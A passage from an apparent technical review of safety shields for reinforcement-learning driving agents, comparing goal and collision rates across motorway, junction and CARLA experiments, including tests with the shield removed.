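The shielded agent without a penalty reached 19 percentage points fewer goals than the unshielded agent, although it had done better on highD. The shield's restrictions can explain only part of this loss, because the penalized agent reached 82.42% of its goals behind the same shield. Switching the shield off changed that figure by less than a percentage point. About 14 of the 19 points therefore depend on what the unpenalized agent had learned.

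With the shield off, the agent trained without a penalty left the road in a third of the runs. It had probably learned to steer too far to one side and let the shield hold the car back. That may also explain why it often arrived too late with the shield on.

Without the shield, its collision rate was much lower in SUMO (4.49%) than on highD (29.27%). This is probably in part because recorded cars on highD could run into it from behind, whereas drivers in SUMO would usually have braked. A car that leaves the road also ends its run before it can hit anyone, so the collision rate alone understates how badly this agent drove.

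### Lane changes behind a set-based mask

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff's lane-change agent never left the road, even without its shield, because a conventional planner steered the car. Wang's agent steered directly, so the difference in that column comes from the actions each agent could take, not the kind of shield.

Each agent used one of two kinds of network. A *multilayer perceptron* processes each observation separately, while a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network also retains information from earlier observations. When the shield was removed for testing, the perceptron agent trained behind it collided in 27% of scenarios and the LSTM agent in 23%. Agents trained without a shield collided in 0.8% and 1.3%, respectively.

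Agents trained without the shield reached 97.1% of their goals with the perceptron and 95.0% with the LSTM. When the shield was added after training, both reached 87% and caused no collisions. Of the agents that had trained with the shield, the LSTM agent reached 87.5% of its goals, but the perceptron agent reached only 75.4%. Adding the shield thus lowered the success rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. Training with it caused no further loss for the LSTM agent but lowered the perceptron agent's rate by about another 12 points.

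If crashes in a simulator do no harm, a lane-change agent can train without the shield and have it added afterwards. This may work well because the agent has only a few manoeuvres to choose from. When the shield masks a lane change, the agent still has a sensible preference among the others. With continuous steering, the shield can interfere with the agent's plan in many more ways.

The shielded agents learned in one million steps instead of three million. But an average training step took 5.46 seconds with the shield and 0.112 seconds without it, so training took about 16 times as long. At first, the unshielded agents changed lanes about five times per scenario and the shielded ones once. Both ended at about 0.2 lane changes per scenario, compared with 0.1 for the recorded drivers.

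The shielded agents also drove at almost the same average speeds as the recorded drivers whose cars they replaced. The shielded agents never came closer to the car ahead than the safe distance, whereas the recorded drivers sometimes did, and the unshielded agents did so even more often.

### The same approach at city junctions

A set-based mask can have a very different effect in city traffic. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff trained agents on recordings from three junctions in Aachen, Germany. The agents chose among 63 combinations of lane, direction and acceleration, plus a fail-safe manoeuvre. An agent lost 10 points whenever the shield could not verify any of the 63 as safe.

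The shield had two parts. The lane checks kept the ego vehicle a safe distance from other cars in its own lane and in any lane it was about to enter. The junction checks kept the ego vehicle from crossing another vehicle's path when that vehicle might be there. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff also trained agents with only one part active. The table shows the goals reached in the test scenarios, with the collisions caused by the ego vehicle in brackets.

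| Shield | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane checks only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction checks only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

Only the complete shield prevented every collision, but its agents reached fewer than a third of their goals. The shield did not use all the rules of urban traffic, so it could make the ego vehicle wait for cars that were required to give way to it. The researchers excluded a fourth, more complex junction because the shielded agent mostly stopped there. They expect that adding more traffic rules would make the shield less conservative.

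The paper concludes from the lane checks that a partial shield can help an agent learn, since it removes bad choices without blocking much else. The results at Bendplatz and Frankenburg support this, as the agent reached more goals and had fewer collisions. At Heckstraße, it did slightly worse on both measures.

The motorway and junction agents both used masks based on set-based prediction, but with the shield, goal rates were about 75–88% for the motorway agents and about 25–30% for the junction agents. The traffic situation can therefore matter more than the family of shield.

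### Faster learning behind a reachability shield

Wang and Althoff's agent trained behind their set-based shield without causing a collision or leaving the road, and it converged much faster than an unshielded agent.

The advantage makes sense because the unshielded agent almost always failed early in training, so nearly all its rewards were negative. Behind the shield, even random plans sometimes reached the goal, so an untrained agent could compare successful and failed runs from the start. Agents rewarded only for how a run ended did about as well as agents also rewarded for progress and safe distances, so the faster learning did not depend on detailed rewards.

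The size of the advantage is uncertain for two reasons. The learning curve measures the agent and the shield together, and part of the early success comes from the shield. The shielded agent also trained without the scenarios that Wang and Althoff removed as infeasible, so if the unshielded agent trained on the full set, it faced harder situations.

The experiment did not test the agent without its shield, so it does not show what the agent had learned about safety. The agent's reward included no penalty for corrections. Wang's earlier agent, also trained without a penalty, drove badly when its shield was off. This agent might too, although the two used different kinds of action.

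### A rule-based shield in CARLA

The rule-based mask used by Mirchevska and colleagues let a lane-change agent learn without causing a collision. In the master's thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* (Delft University of Technology, 2021), Zoon tested an agent with its shield removed. The agent, a deep Q-network trained in the open-source driving simulator CARLA, chose an action every 1.5 seconds and had to drive along a straight, one-lane road without hitting other vehicles.

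One of Zoon's shields predicts the state after an action and checks whether that state is safe. Another compares the action with a cautious reference driver's choice and accepts the action if it falls within a certain range. Both check the agent's actions from the highest Q-value to the lowest and execute the first safe one. The agent had no collisions during training with either shield.

Zoon also tried two ways for the agent to learn from actions the shield had overruled. One adds fabricated experiences of those actions to the training data, and the other changes the loss function used to update the network's Q-values. The table shows averages over five trained agents, each tested for 100 episodes. All the shielded agents in the table trained behind the shield that predicts the next state.

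| Training | Shield in the test | Collisions per km | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | off | 0.2 | 5.5 m/s |
| Shield, no learning from overruled actions | on | 0 | 6.5 m/s |
| Shield, no learning from overruled actions | off | 1.1 | 5.2 m/s |
| Shield, fabricated experiences | off | 0 | 6.0 m/s |
| Shield, changed loss function | off | 0 | 7.0 m/s |

Zoon's results resemble Wang's. Agents that learned nothing from the shield's interventions drove worse on their own than unshielded agents, and by the end of training the shield was overruling about one in three of their actions. Collision rates varied widely among the five agents, with a standard deviation of 1.8 per kilometre. Zoon explains that the network had no experience of unsafe actions, so their Q-values were almost random and only some agents happened to rank those actions low.

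The agents that learned from overruled actions had no collisions when driving without the shield, unlike the unshielded agents. Zoon suggests that the shield gave them more examples to learn from, because it intervened more often than an unshielded agent crashed. The shield also rejected some actions that would not have led directly to a collision, so the agents learned to keep more distance.

However, the task was simple, and the agent had perfect information about its surroundings. At 6 m/s, the five agents with fabricated experiences drove at most 90 km in the test. With zero collisions over that distance, the true rate could still be as high as one every 30 km, at 95% confidence. The changed loss function was also less reliable than its row suggests, because Zoon replaced one run in which a numerical error had kept the agent from learning.

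### Putting the barrier into the reward

If an agent can learn from a shield's corrections, it might also learn directly from the rule behind them. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, tested this with connected vehicles that cross a four-way junction and share their states by radio. No shield corrects them. At every step, the training program inserts the vehicles' actions into a barrier condition and calculates a value $\psi$, which is negative if the actions violate the condition. The penalty grows with the violation until it reaches 1:

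$$\rho(\psi)=-\min\left\{\max\left\{-\frac{\psi}{\psi_{\text{th}}},\,0\right\},\,1\right\}.$$

The threshold $\psi_{\text{th}}$ sets the violation at which the penalty stops growing. In the motorway scene, the simple barrier condition with $\gamma=1$ gives $\psi=-11.25-3.75a$ for an acceleration $a$. With a threshold of 15, the penalty is 0 for braking at 3 m/s², 0.25 for braking at 2 m/s², 0.75 for holding speed and 1 for accelerating at 1 m/s². The agent thus learns how wrong an action is without having to crash. The penalty stays at 1 for any stronger acceleration, so too low a threshold would bring back part of the vanishing-gradient problem.

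Xu and Alrifaee compared this reward with one based on distances and one based on time to collision, each with a range of settings. A policy gained one point for every vehicle that reached its exit within a minute, lost one for every collision, and lost a small amount for uncomfortable driving. The last column shows how strongly a barrier shield would have corrected the best policy. They calculated these corrections but did not apply them.

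| Safety reward | Average score | Standard deviation across settings | Best score | Remaining correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The barrier reward's main advantage was that it was easier to tune. It has one safety setting instead of two, and every value the researchers tried gave a positive score. The best time-to-collision policy was nearly as good, and its settings were at the edge of the tested range, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap further. The averages also depend on which settings they included.

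A vehicle can still gain by breaking the barrier condition, because the penalty for endangering other vehicles is averaged over all of them. With ten others at the junction, a vehicle that violates the condition towards one loses at most 0.033 points per step, while driving at full speed earns up to 0.1. The vehicles were also small models with a top speed of 1 m/s. None of the agents trained behind a shield, so the experiment doesn't show whether a barrier reward works better than a shield with a correction penalty.

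*CBF-RL* (2025) combines a barrier filter, which corrects the agent's actions during training, with a barrier term in the reward. The finished policy runs without the filter. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world.

This is evidence that a policy can learn safety constraints well enough to work without its filter, at least in those tasks, but the policy alone doesn't have the filter's guarantee. The closest test in driving is of Wang's penalized agent, which still needed its shield because it crashed or left the road in almost 5% of highD scenarios when the shield was off.

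### Separating the shield from the rest of the experiment

The driving experiments differ in much more than the family of shield.

| Experiment | Shield | What the agent chooses | Learns from corrections | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | barrier, projection | turning rate and acceleration | with and without | recorded, and SUMO |
| Krasowski, Wang and Althoff | set-based, masking | lane changes | no | recorded |
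| Wang and Althoff | set-based, projection | two-second plans | no | recorded |
| Zoon | rule-based, replacement | discrete actions | with and without | simulated, one lane |

The effect of learning from the shield's corrections is the easiest to isolate. Wang and Zoon each changed only whether the agent learned from them, keeping the shield, actions and traffic the same. In both studies, agents that learned from the corrections did much better in the removal test, although the studies used different shield families and learning algorithms. Dependence on a shield is therefore not limited to one family, and designers can reduce it without changing the shield.

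The collision rates of 29.27% and 23% are not enough to conclude that agents depend more on barrier shields than on set-based masks. Wang ran 40-second scenarios and counted every collision, whereas Krasowski, Wang and Althoff ran scenarios of about 12.5 seconds and excluded collisions that other vehicles caused. A different network behind the same mask can also account for most of the gap, since the perceptron agent had a collision rate of 27%.

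The goal rates have the same problem. The barrier shield raised the rate on highD from 83% to 93%, while the set-based mask lowered it from 95% to 87.5% for the LSTM agent. But the unshielded lane-change agent had an easier task because a planner did its steering, so it had less to gain from a shield.

Wang and Althoff ran a barrier shield and a set-based shield in the same simulator, but with random actions, so their comparison doesn't show how either shield affects learning. To isolate the effect of the kind of shield, researchers would have to train the same agent behind each one, with the same actions, reward and traffic, repeat the training several times, and then switch the shields off.
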